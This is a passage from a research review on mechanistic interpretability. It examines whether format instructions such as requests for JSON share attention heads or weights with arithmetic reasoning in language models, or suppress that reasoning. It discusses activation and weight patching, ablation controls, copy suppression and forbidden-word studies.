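A direct check would be to ablate the head while the model answers "Yes" or "No" and see whether the logits of the digits 1 to 5 rise. A rise would show only that one answer format suppresses another. The hypothesis about reasoning also requires that the head weaken the components that work out the verdict.

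### A repair for 9.8 and 9.11

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports a much stronger result on attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the question was placed between "Q:" and "A:", but answered correctly when the question was followed only by "Answer:". It also usually failed with its official chat template. The required reply is the same in each case, so the difference is in the input format.

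Copying the activations of whole layers from the working prompt into the failing one produced gibberish. Copying just the attention output worked only at layer 10, and the reverse copy made the working prompt fail. According to Sandoval, any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough, seven were too few, and odd-numbered heads never worked.

The 100% success rate comes from 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable token and should have given the same reply every time. The runs therefore amount to one observation, and the reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% does not measure how the model would do on other questions. The reported 95% error rate with the chat template is puzzling, because at temperature 0 the same prompt should fail always or never, apart from numerical noise.

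Other number pairs give a better idea of how general the repair is:

| Pair | Error in the "Q: A:" prompt? | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Yes | Yes |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Yes | No |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | No | – |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | No | – |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | No | – |

Only two pairs showed the error, and the patch repaired one of them, but the text describes this as success on 80% of the pairs.

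The division into even and odd heads is hard to believe. A head's number has no meaning in the architecture, and if 16 useful heads were placed at random among 32, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones is about 1 in 600 million. Sandoval also reports testing every combination of 1 to 16 heads in each group 50 times, which comes to 131,070 combinations and about 6.6 million runs. The whole project reportedly took four to five hours on one processor with one prompt at a time, which would require more than 360 runs per second.

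The paper is also inconsistent on basic points. An appendix describes the "Q: A:" prompt as the one that always works, but the main text reports that it always fails. One figure shows individual even-numbered heads repairing the error, but the text says that seven together can't. An error in the code or analysis seems a more likely explanation than an undiscovered principle of transformer design.

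The patch might work for a reason unrelated to comparing numbers. In "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?", the right answer is also the first number, so a patch that makes the model repeat the first number would also appear to fix the error. Swapping the two numbers would test this. The token alignment is also doubtful, because the method copies activations by position number and the opening "Q:" shifts every later token.

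One negative result concerns the idea that format words draw attention away from the problem. In layer 10, format tokens supplied 75.6% of the attention output in failing prompts and 59.4% in working ones. When Sandoval set this share to values between 40% and 60%, the error remained. If this holds up, the extra attention to the format was a symptom rather than the cause. No replication of this result or of the repair appears to have been published.

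### Repairing arithmetic across notations

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports repairs on far more problems, though it works with MLP neurons instead of heads. Notation affects the accuracy of the models it tests. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of a set of multiplications when they were written as Python code, 75.4% when they were written in symbols, and 65.3% when they were written as word problems.

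The researchers ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards by their effect on the answer in each notation and kept those near the top of all three lists. They then found calculations that the model got right in code or words but wrong in symbols. For each one, they copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed run.

Copying the activations of about 50 selected neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but results varied more when they came from code. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared arithmetic circuit, not from separate circuits for each notation.

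But the successful run and the failed run have the same correct answer, and these neurons help produce it. In Llama-3-8B, a simple probe could read the answer at the last token by layer 19, well within the patched range, so the patch may have delivered a finished answer. If so, it would have corrected the output whatever had gone wrong earlier, including a failure by the heads in layers 15 and 16 that bring the numbers to the last token. The study did not test attention heads.

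Patching in activations from a problem with different numbers would help settle this. If the model then gave that problem's answer, the neurons would be carrying a result. The researchers describe this control but give no figures for it.

The same difficulty would arise with JSON. Suppose a model answers the baker's problem correctly with a bare 29 but incorrectly in JSON. Copying late MLP activations from the first run into the second would probably make the JSON answer 29, even if the format request had disrupted an earlier head. To find the cause, a researcher would have to patch earlier components one at a time and look for the earliest one that corrects the answer.

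### Different heads in the reasoning and in the answer

All of these experiments use direct answers, but Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, examined a model that reasons at length and writes structured codes as it goes. Qwen3-14B read hospital discharge summaries and selected diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. In a code such as N18.9, the first letter marks a broad clinical area. Because the model writes that letter as a single token, Saha Roy could measure how each of the model's 1,600 heads affected the choice of letter.

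The heads that matter when the model writes the letter, which the study calls the emission set, are mostly in middle and late layers. Removing the top eight reduced the model's preference for its chosen letter by 62%. Copying their outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 67% of that preference. Copying the outputs of the top 40 restored 86%, compared with 4% for 40 random heads.

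To test whether the choice was already present in the reasoning, Saha Roy cut the text off at earlier points and had the model name a code immediately. For 36% of the 2,064 choices, the model could reliably name the right clinical area before it reached the letter, typically seven tokens earlier. A different group of heads, mainly in layers 12 to 23, was important at that stage. This prose-time set shares none of its top eight heads with the emission set. It shares nine of its top 40, when about one would be expected by chance.

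Ablating the two sets at different places in the text separated them further. The figures measure how much of the preference for the right letter disappeared when the model had to name a code early. A value above 1 means the preference reversed.

| Heads removed (top 16) | Removed during the preceding prose | Removed while naming the code |
|---|---|---|
| Prose-time set | 1.32 | 0.48 |
| Emission set | 0.16 | 1.01 |

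When the prose-time heads were missing but the original reasoning stayed in place, the preference for the letter fell by only 23% as much as in the early test, because the emission heads could still read the words the model had already written. So the two sets do not divide simply into one that decides and one that writes the decision down. Saha Roy therefore distinguishes between a choice one can elicit from the model and a choice the model has made. For the other 64% of choices, the method found no such point in the prose since the previous code.

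The emission set isn't a format circuit either. As in the multiple-choice studies, the measurements only compare letters with one another, so they can't identify what makes the model write a code at all. No condition has the model give the same diagnosis in another form. Separating the reasoning from the answer is still useful for a study of JSON, because a head that matters in the reasoning field may have little effect in the answer field.

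The study also includes a control that format experiments could adopt. Saha Roy ran the same procedure at places in the prose where the model was not choosing a code, using a random letter as the target. The procedure still classed 309 heads as helpful and 282 as harmful, so Saha Roy subtracted each head's effect at these neutral places from the final rankings. Without a similar correction, a search for heads that lower the right answer's score in JSON could return many heads that affect numbers or letters everywhere.

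### JSON with written reasoning

No published study appears to have patched individual heads while a model writes its reasoning and answer in JSON. Lee and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy but did not patch heads. The "mechanistic evidence" in *Capacity, Not Format* comes from classifying errors and changing prompts and settings. Dura and colleagues patched heads between runs with written reasoning and runs with direct answers, but had no JSON condition. Feldhus and colleagues leave open whether their pattern of shared judgment and separate formatters extends to written reasoning, structured output or tool calls.

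Even a small version of the test would be informative. A researcher could copy the outputs of the heads that carry "19" to the last token of the baker's problem into a JSON run in which the baker sells 17 rolls. The outputs would come from another JSON run in one condition and from a bare-number run in the other. If only the outputs from JSON changed the answer from 31 to 29, the heads would be carrying the quantity in a format-specific form. If both sets of outputs worked equally well on problems that the model tends to get wrong in JSON, the researcher could next look for the cause in later components.

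## Testing whether shared heads also share weights

Patching or ablating a whole head cannot show whether JSON and arithmetic depend on the same weights inside it. A head's weights form four matrices, and each task may depend on a different matrix or on a different part of the same one.

### Two tasks in one matrix

Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. To decide how much to attend to an earlier position j, the head multiplies xᵢ by its query matrix W_Q and xⱼ by its key matrix W_K, and compares the results:

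score(i, j) = (xᵢW_Q) · (xⱼW_K) / √d

Here d is the number of dimensions in the head. The head then rescales the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ that add up to one. Its value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O determine what it adds to the stream:

output(i) = sum over j of aᵢⱼ xⱼW_VW_O

Suppose the product W_VW_O acts on only two directions in the residual stream, one for a quantity such as 19 and one for the requested format. Its two rows are (2, 0) and (0, 3). A quantity signal of (1, 0) comes out as (2, 0), and a format signal of (0, 1) comes out as (0, 3). Changing the 2 to 0 erases the quantity and leaves the format intact, so the tasks share the head but not these weights. If the format signal is (0.6, 0.8) instead, it comes out as (1.2, 2.4), and the same edit reduces it to (0, 2.4), so the tasks share some of their weights.

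In a real head, nobody knows the relevant directions in advance. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for them in *Beyond Components* using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. They multiplied each piece by a number between 0 and 1, then trained these numbers to preserve the model's predictions with as few pieces as possible. On the name task, only a few pieces mattered, and a single head that copies names to the output had several overlapping functions.

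This method always produces pieces at right angles to one another, even though a model's functions may not be arranged that way. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) suggests that a head detects a concept through a combination of a few pieces, which would let it detect more concepts than it has pieces. Two tasks could then use some of the same pieces in different combinations.

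Most attention heads seem to have several functions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small perform at least two tasks. One head copies digits and also helps complete a certain kind of web address. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the operation it served, excluding attention to uninformative tokens. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. As Kadem and Zheng point out, ablating a head with several functions shows that the head is important but not which of its functions was needed.

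*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) proves a limit on what one head can do when its output goes to a simple linear classifier. One head is enough to find either the smallest or the largest number in a list, but it cannot support both tasks at once unless its value vectors have many dimensions or it uses high-precision numbers, relative to the size of the problem. Two tasks can therefore compete for a head in principle, though the theorem doesn't establish whether JSON and arithmetic come close to the limit.

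### Separate heads with shared weights

Grouped-query attention does the opposite, making different heads share weights by design. Each layer of Mistral-7B has 32 heads with their own query and output matrices, but only eight sets of key and value matrices. Four heads use each set, so each head shares two of its four matrices with three other heads. This saves memory because the model stores fewer keys and values as it generates text.

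Suppose head 4 helps with JSON, head 6 helps with arithmetic, and both belong to the same group. The JSON and arithmetic circuits have no heads in common, so their Jaccard overlap is zero. But any change to the group's shared key matrix that alters where head 4 attends may also alter where head 6 attends.

This also complicates patching. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in Mistral-7B, warns that patching one head may have little effect because the other heads in its group may do a similar job and can maintain the original answer. The study therefore also patched all four heads in a group at once.

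TransformerLens, a library for this kind of research, can hide the sharing because it gives each head its own copy of the shared matrices, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* notes. Separate copies are convenient for patching activations, but editing only one would produce a model that the real architecture doesn't allow. A researcher who edits key or value weights has to make the same change to every copy in the group.

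### Patching weights instead of activations

Activation patching shows where a signal takes effect, but it doesn't identify the weights that produced the signal. Suppose an early MLP block detects the request for JSON, and a head in a middle layer carries that information to the last token. Patching the head changes the format of the reply, even though the weights that detect the request are in the MLP block.

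*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests parameters directly by copying one component's weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, then running the base model on a prompt that contains an instruction. For a head, the method copies only the query and output matrices, because several heads may share the key and value matrices. For an MLP neuron, it copies all the weights that determine when the neuron activates and what it writes.

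No single token shows whether a reply follows an instruction, so Sun and colleagues measure success with a direction in the residual stream. To find this direction, they run the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, such as "write in capital letters", and average the difference in the stream at one position. They use the direction from the layer where adding it to the base model is most effective at making that model follow the instruction.

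Write F for the similarity between a model's residual stream at that point and this direction. As in activation patching, the restoration score for a component is the share of the gap that the patch closes, here averaged over prompts:

(F_patched − F_base) / (F_tuned − F_base)

A faster version estimates the numerator from gradients:

F_patched − F_base ≈ sum over the copied weights of (θ_tuned − θ_base) × ∂F/∂θ

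Here θ is a single weight, and the gradient comes from the base model. This is attribution patching applied to weights. An exact test of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B took 5.6 days, while the estimate took five seconds. In three Llama models, the two methods agreed on about two-thirds of the top 20 heads. They agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model, but on only about half in the 8- and 13-billion-parameter models. The estimate is therefore better for making a shortlist than for a final ranking.

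### Where tuning stores instruction following

Sun and colleagues studied six instructions from IFEval, including ones to avoid commas, add a title and write in capitals. None of the six asked for JSON. The directions they extracted for the benchmark's other instructions were too weak to use.

For the capitals instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, weight patching mostly selected MLP neurons in early layers. Copying activations from the tuned model instead mostly identified heads and neurons in the middle layers. Ablating a few of these heads made the model much worse at following the instruction, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of this ability. Ablating the early neurons and restoring them both had large effects. Neurons in later layers were also necessary and largely sufficient for turning the signal into output.

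The researchers conclude that early neurons create the signal, middle-layer heads gather and route it, and later neurons carry it out. To check the link between the first two stages, they traced each of the top 20 heads back to the neurons that supply it. On average, weight patching had also selected 34% to 37% of these neurons, depending on the model. For the best-matching head, the figure was 54% to 57%.

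If JSON works the same way, a head that matters for both format and arithmetic might only route signals that other weights create. Different instructions also seem to rely on partly separate weights. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons selected for one instruction, the base model usually improved more on that instruction than on any of the other five.

However, the method favours neurons over heads, because it copies all of a neuron's weights but only two of a head's four matrices. Tuning changed the MLP blocks more than the attention weights, which fits the researchers' conclusion but doesn't show which changes mattered.

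Weight patching also detects only differences between the two models. If the base model can already do arithmetic and tuning doesn't change the relevant weights, those weights will score close to zero. A researcher looking for shared weights would therefore need one pair of models that differ in their ability to follow formats and another pair that differ in their ability to do arithmetic.

### Transplanting one head during training

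*Copying Before Suppression* copies all four of a head's matrices from the end of training into an early checkpoint of the same model. This is possible because each head in the models it studies has its own keys and values. At the early checkpoint, three Pythia models wrongly rank the repeated name above the other name in the name task. The transplanted head is the one that lowers the repeated name's score most in the finished model.

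| Model | Logit difference, early | With the transplanted head | End of training | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

One head's weights were enough to reverse the early preference in all three models. The random heads are a somewhat easy comparison because the study excluded the 20 heads that contribute most to the right name. But in another control, multiplying the early head's own output by 16 only moved the smallest model's logit difference from −0.75 to −0.54, so training had changed what the head computes and not just the size of its output.

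Transplanting weights also had a different effect from patching activations. In the smallest model, inserting the finished head's activations into the early checkpoint raised the logit difference by 0.58, while transplanting its weights raised it by 1.60. Patching inserts an output that the finished head has already computed, whereas a transplanted head computes a new output from its inputs in the early model.

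So a head can hold much of an ability in its own weights, unlike the routing heads that Sun and colleagues describe. But these transplants were scored only on the name task, so we don't know whether the same weights are also used for other tasks.

### Splitting a head's matrices into parts

Copying a whole head cannot separate two functions inside it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each weight matrix into subcomponents. As in singular value decomposition, each subcomponent reads one direction and writes one direction. Unlike in singular value decomposition, the directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

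The training procedure looks for subcomponents of which only a few are necessary for any given token. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged, so the procedure searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most and trains to reduce that change. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, it found about 10,000 active subcomponents. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token position.

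Head 1 in layer 1 of this model uses some of the same weights for two behaviours. It gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, which depends on query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329. It also attends to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks, using the same query subcomponent with key subcomponent 119. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Editing key subcomponent 119 should mainly affect attention to punctuation and brackets.

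Both behaviours also extend to other heads in the layer, because most query and key subcomponents have weights in several heads. A head can therefore contain several functions, each spread over several heads. If format and arithmetic are arranged like this, counting shared heads gives only a rough idea of how many weights they share.

Some of the subcomponents handle formatting. Given the text "<u, v", the model assigns a probability of 54.7% to the closing bracket ">". One subcomponent involved is active while a left angle bracket remains open, and another is active on HTML and other markup. Removing two MLP subcomponents lowered the probability of ">" to 4.6% and raised that of other closing symbols, such as ")". The model still predicted a closing symbol but no longer favored the correct one, so the weights for predicting that a symbol will close and for choosing which symbol are at least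 partly separate.

Bushnaq and colleagues also show that a search can easily underestimate how many weights two tasks share if it stops at the smallest set of subcomponents that works. They traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her" and "The prince lost" with "his". Their strict search required the result to hold when any other subcomponents were removed, including the most damaging combinations it could find. It returned 150 subcomponents for the princess and 160 for the prince, with 95 in common at the same positions. A looser search, which only required the selected subcomponents to produce the right word when everything else was off, returned six for each sentence, with none in common.

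The method is still far from exact. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training. Longer searches also found combinations that made its output collapse. A model with 67 million parameters is also too small to be a good test of arithmetic in word problems.

### A test that would settle the question

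To test for shared weights directly, a researcher would remove a weight component that matters for JSON, such as one subcomponent of a shared head's output matrix. They would then measure how often the model produces valid JSON and how often it gets the arithmetic right. The arithmetic test should ask for a bare number, so that broken JSON can't count as a reasoning error. The researcher would then repeat the experiment with a component that matters for arithmetic.

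Almost any edit does some damage, so the test needs random edits for comparison. These should change the same matrices by the same amount. They should also have a similar average effect on the head's output, because otherwise they might alter only weights that the prompts never use. If the edit being tested changes key or value weights that several heads share, the random edits must do so too.

Write L for the number of percentage points of arithmetic accuracy that an edit costs. A simple measure of sharing is

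(L_format − L_random) / (L_arithmetic − L_random)

Suppose removing the format component lowers arithmetic accuracy by 6 points, random edits lower it by 2, and removing an arithmetic component of similar size lowers it by 42. The result is (6 − 2)/(42 − 2) = 0.1, so the format weights do little for arithmetic. A result near 1 would mean that the same weights serve both. A negative result would mean that the format edit did less harm than random edits. If the format edit raised accuracy, that would suggest interference.

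No published study appears to have run this test on a format and a reasoning task. The closest precedent for the design is *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which used weights alone to identify heads in GPT-2 XL that seemed to implement a given relation, such as country to capital. It then removed all the heads identified for one relation and measured accuracy on that relation and on a control task.

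| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy on the relation | Same, with random heads removed | Accuracy on the control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 38 | 88% → 0% | 88% → 86% | 71% → 72% |
| Name copying | 133 | 76% → 0% | 76% → 65% | 71% → 60% |
| Object to category | 99 | 71% → 32% | 71% → 70% | 71% → 41% |

The capital heads were specific to their relation, but the category heads also mattered for the control task. The study removed whole heads, so this overlap could come from shared weights or from separate weights in the same heads.

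Bushnaq and colleagues made the kind of edit this test needs, though for a different purpose. They rewrote one subcomponent by hand so that their model completed every emoticon as a surprised face, then measured how much its other predictions changed.

The closest work in subject matter is on model merging. Sun and colleagues combined a version of Llama-2-13B tuned on instructions with one tuned on mathematics. For each component, they blended the two models' weight changes in proportion to its two weight-patching scores. If a head scored 0.3 for instructions and 0.1 for mathematics, the merged head received three-quarters of the instruction model's weight change and one-quarter of the mathematics model's.

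| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on instructions | 35.5 | 42.1 | 7.3 |
| Tuned on mathematics | 21.8 | 57.8 | 12.9 |
| Merged by plain averaging | 29.1 | 61.8 | 12.7 |
| Merged with WIDEN, an earlier method | 30.8 | 66.0 | 14.6 |
| Merged with weight-patching scores | 37.9 | 64.1 | 14.0 |

The merged model beat each tuned model at that model's speciality, so the weight changes for following instructions and for mathematics are largely compatible. This is some evidence against a severe conflict over weights. But the comparison lacks a merge with the scores shuffled among components, which would show whether choosing the right components mattered. IFEval and GSM8K also test the two abilities separately, so the result doesn't show how well the model reasons in a required format.

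*RAIN-Merging* (2026) relies more directly on the idea that two behaviours can use different directions in a matrix. It adds the weight changes from instruction tuning to a reasoning model, after removing the part that would act on activations at the special tokens that mark the model's thinking. In the two-direction example, this is like allowing changes to the 3 but not to the 2. This protects the thinking format but doesn't identify the weights that do the arithmetic.

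A first version of the full test could use the models that Sun and colleagues merged. A researcher could copy the components that score highest for instruction following into the mathematics model, a few at a time, and measure IFEval and GSM8K scores after each step. Copying the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers would provide the baseline.

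## Testing whether format heads suppress reasoning heads

Even if formatting and arithmetic shared no heads or weights, a request for JSON could still make a model worse at arithmetic, because a head that responds to the request could weaken the heads that carry the numbers. To show that this happens, researchers need evidence for four claims:

1. The format instruction activates certain heads.
2. The activity of these heads lowers the contribution of the reasoning components. For example, a head that should attend to "19" attends to it less.
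3. Blocking the signal from the format heads to the reasoning components restores the reasoning.
4. The effect is absent when the prompt doesn't contain the format instruction.

Several other problems can look like suppression of reasoning. For example, a late head might lower the logit of "29" directly, causing the model to give a wrong answer even though the reasoning heads functioned normally.

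Output tokens also compete for probability. Suppose the model is about to start its reply, and the only candidates are "29" with a logit of 4 and "{" with a logit of 2. The probability of "29" is then 88%. If a format head raises the logit of "{" to 6, the probability of "29" falls to 12%, although its logit is still 4. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the logits of "29" and "31" at the position where the number should appear.

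Finally, the model may never have started the reasoning, for example because the JSON left no room for it. In that case, no head is suppressing the reasoning, so removing format heads will not restore it.

### The interaction test

Suppose a researcher suspects a head in layer 8. Under JSON, the logit difference between "29" and "31" is 1.0, and removing the head raises it to 2.8. The head seems to harm the arithmetic, but it might do so in any format. The researcher therefore also removes it when the model answers in free text. The interaction is the difference between the two changes:

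interaction = (change under JSON) − (change in free text)

| Condition | Head intact | Head removed | Change | Interaction with JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 1.0 | 2.8 | +1.8 | |
| Free text, if the harm depends on the format | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Free text, if the harm does not depend on the format | 4.0 | 5.8 | +1.8 | 0 |

The interaction is also how much the gap between the formats shrinks when the head is removed. With the head intact, the gap is 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0. If removing the head lowers free text to 3.8, the gap becomes 3.8 − 2.8 = 1.0, so the head accounts for two-thirds of the original gap. If free text instead rises to 5.8, the gap is still 3.0, which means the head lowers the score for the right answer by the same amount whether or not the prompt requests JSON.

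The result can depend on what replaces the head's output. An average over JSON prompts would still contain the signal that the reply should be JSON, so the suppression might continue. An average over free-text prompts, or the head's output from a matched free-text run, would remove that signal.

The test also needs random heads from the same layers for comparison, and a second instruction unrelated to the format, such as a request to be polite. If the head does the same harm with this second instruction, it is responding to extra instructions in general.

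### Separating the routes

A positive interaction doesn't show how the head does its harm. It might weaken the reasoning heads only under JSON, or it might lower the logit of "29" directly, but only under JSON. Path patching can separate these routes. The researcher takes the suspected head's output from a free-text run and inserts it into the JSON run, but only along selected connections. The results might look like this:

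| Where the JSON run receives the head's free-text output | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.0 |
| Everywhere | 2.8 |
| Only at the heads that carry the numbers | 2.5 |
| Only at the final logits | 1.2 |

These results would support the view that the head suppresses reasoning, because most of the improvement comes through the number-carrying heads. If the values in the last two rows were swapped, the head would mainly be lowering the answer's score. The improvements from the separate routes don't have to add up to 1.8, since the routes can affect one another. The researcher should also check whether the number-carrying heads attend more to "19" after the patch.

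In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) allowed direct paths to pass through MLP blocks but not through other attention heads. This suited their task, in which they studied only attention heads. In arithmetic, however, Nikankin and colleagues found that the MLP blocks do most of the calculating, so this definition would not distinguish a head that disrupts the subtraction from one that lowers the score of the finished answer. To separate them, the researcher has to hold the MLP outputs fixed when testing the direct route to the logits, and test the route through the MLP blocks separately.

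Testing only the direct connection between two components can also miss suppression. *Copying Before Suppression* tested how the first MLP block affects a head that suppresses a repeated name. Replacing the block's output with its output for a sentence without the repetition made the head attend less to the repeated name in all three models. But changing only the direct connection from the block to the head didn't change the head's attention. The influence travelled through components in between, which the study did not identify. A format head could likewise suppress a reasoning head through a third component.

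### Two kinds of suppression in one circuit

The name task in GPT-2 small has well-studied examples of both routes. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three heads copy "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers.

Four earlier heads, in layers 7 and 8, keep the name movers from attending to "John". These S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") attend mainly to the second "John" and redirect the name movers' attention by changing their queries. To show this, Wang and colleagues replaced only the signal from the four heads to the name movers' queries with the signal from sentences that had three different names. The name movers then gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the preference for "Mary" fell. The signal contains both the name to avoid and its position, and the position matters more.

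Like the S-inhibition heads, a format circuit that suppresses reasoning would have to change where later heads attend. The S-inhibition heads, however, improve the answer by steering other heads away from the wrong name.

Two heads in layers 10 and 11 directly lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers because they attend to names and lower those names' scores. When the researchers patched only the direct path from these heads to the logits, the preference for "Mary" increased. They suggest that the heads may help the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

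*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general explanation for the negative head in layer 10. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" again. Lowering the logit for "love" makes "war" more likely.

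The head's weights support this account. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. In a simplified test of where the head attends, for 96% of the vocabulary, the head attended most strongly to the token that the model was about to predict. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text. Most of the head's effect on prediction error came through the direct path to the logits.

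So a head that seems to suppress the right answer on one task may suppress any word the model is about to repeat. The inhibitory heads that Feldhus and colleagues found in judging tasks might also have a more general function.

Copy suppression could produce a false positive in the interaction test. Suppose the model writes "29 rolls are left" in a JSON reasoning field and then has to repeat 29 in the answer field. A copy-suppressing head might lower the logit of "29" there. If the free-text condition is a bare number with no earlier 29, the head would not lower the logit, and the interaction would be positive because of the repetition rather than the JSON. Researchers can avoid this by giving the model the same written reasoning in both conditions.

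### Heads that seemed to favour facts

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a small change to an experiment can overturn an explanation of suppression. Each prompt states a falsehood and then repeats the sentence without its last word for the model to complete, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can either repeat "Indonesian" or recall "English". Ortu and colleagues had earlier identified heads that favour the fact, and suggested that they do so by suppressing the false word.

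Campregher and colleagues reproduced the main effect. In GPT-2, they multiplied the attention that two of these heads, including the copy-suppressing head in layer 10, gave to the false word. Multiplying it by 10 raised the number of prompts that the model completed with the fact from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. When they strengthened random heads in the same layers by up to the same factor, the model still mostly repeated the falsehood.

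They then replaced the falsehood in each prompt with the truth. Strengthening the heads made the model give the right answer less often, though it should have made little difference if the heads suppressed only falsehoods. At a multiplier of 10, both GPT-2 and the larger Pythia-6.9B answered correctly less than 70% of the time, and Pythia often wrote "the" or "also" instead. This suggests that the heads suppress copying in general, whether the copied word is true or false.

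The rise in correct answers may not have depended much on remembered facts either. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence already contained the right answer. At a multiplier of 10, the model completed 71% of these prompts correctly, compared with 23% of the others. Once the false word was suppressed, the model could often copy the right one from elsewhere in the prompt.

The study also shows that averages can hide opposing effects. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the stated falsehood when the answer was a location but the fact when the answer was a language, so its average effect over all the prompts was close to zero. Researchers looking for suppression should therefore report results separately for different operations, such as addition and multiplication.

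### Instructions not to say a word

Copy suppression needs no instruction, but a model can also lower a word's score because the prompt forbids it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully in one word without saying a forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", one prompt forbade "California" and the other forbade an irrelevant word such as "Florida". Because both prompts had the same kind of instruction, comparing them isolated the effect of forbidding the right answer. On average, forbidding it reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000.

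The final residual stream in this model is the sum of 1,057 outputs, nearly all from attention heads. The researchers took these outputs from the run in which the right answer was forbidden and inserted them into the final sum of the other run, starting with the most important. Inserting 35 of them, from 28 heads and 7 MLP blocks, lowered the right answer's score as much as inserting all 1,057. The two larger Llama-2 models required 36 and 34 outputs.

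This method measures only direct effects on the output, because later components can't respond to what the researchers insert. It doesn't show whether a component pushes against "California" or has stopped promoting it. A head that normally recalls the fact could be among the 35 because the instruction had weakened it earlier in the run, which would mean that recall itself was suppressed.

For the ten most important heads, direct suppression seems more likely. On average, they gave 20% of their attention to the forbidden word, while the remaining heads gave it less than 1%. Their weights also tend to lower the score of whatever word they attend to. The rest of the 28 heads varied more, and the researchers could not fully explain how even one head selects the word it attends to.

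They did find that these heads can suppress the wrong word. The model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3% when the irrelevant word "floor" was forbidden. When the researchers changed "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the most likely answer. Restoring only the top suppressing head's output raised "California" to 37.3%, making it the most likely answer again. Heads that respond to a format request could similarly lower a number's score because it appears near the request.

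Suppression can also fail. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of replies when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. Rana then compared successes and failures among prompts with similar starting probabilities. In the highest group, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 when the model obeyed and by 0.19 when it didn't. Some of this difference is expected, because a word the model uses despite the instruction must still have a fairly high probability.

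In the last layer, the MLP block promoted the forbidden word and the attention heads suppressed it. For the highest group, the MLP block added 9.7 logits when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it failed, while attention subtracted 1.2 and 0.8. The failures therefore involved both a stronger push towards the word and weaker suppression.

Rana also patched the residual stream at the last token, copying it from a run without the instruction. When the model had obeyed, patching after the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38. This was bound to happen, since replacing the whole stream there replaces the output. But patching after layer 25, with two layers still to run, raised the probability by at most 0.07. The last two layers could apparently suppress the word again, presumably by reading the instruction from earlier tokens. This suggests that the model recalls the word and then suppresses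 it near the output.

Rana found that the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures. A better indicator was whether the instruction had raised the word's probability, which happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In a format experiment, researchers should likewise check how much attention the request for JSON receives when the model answers correctly.

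However, Rana averaged attention over all the heads in a layer, which could hide the effects of a few specialised ones. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports only modest changes in average attention when a prompt tells a model to avoid a concept, but large increases in attention to that concept in several middle and late heads. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tests every head in Llama 3 8B Instruct and finds that most have almost no effect on the forbidden word, while a few raise or lower its logit by up to 4.

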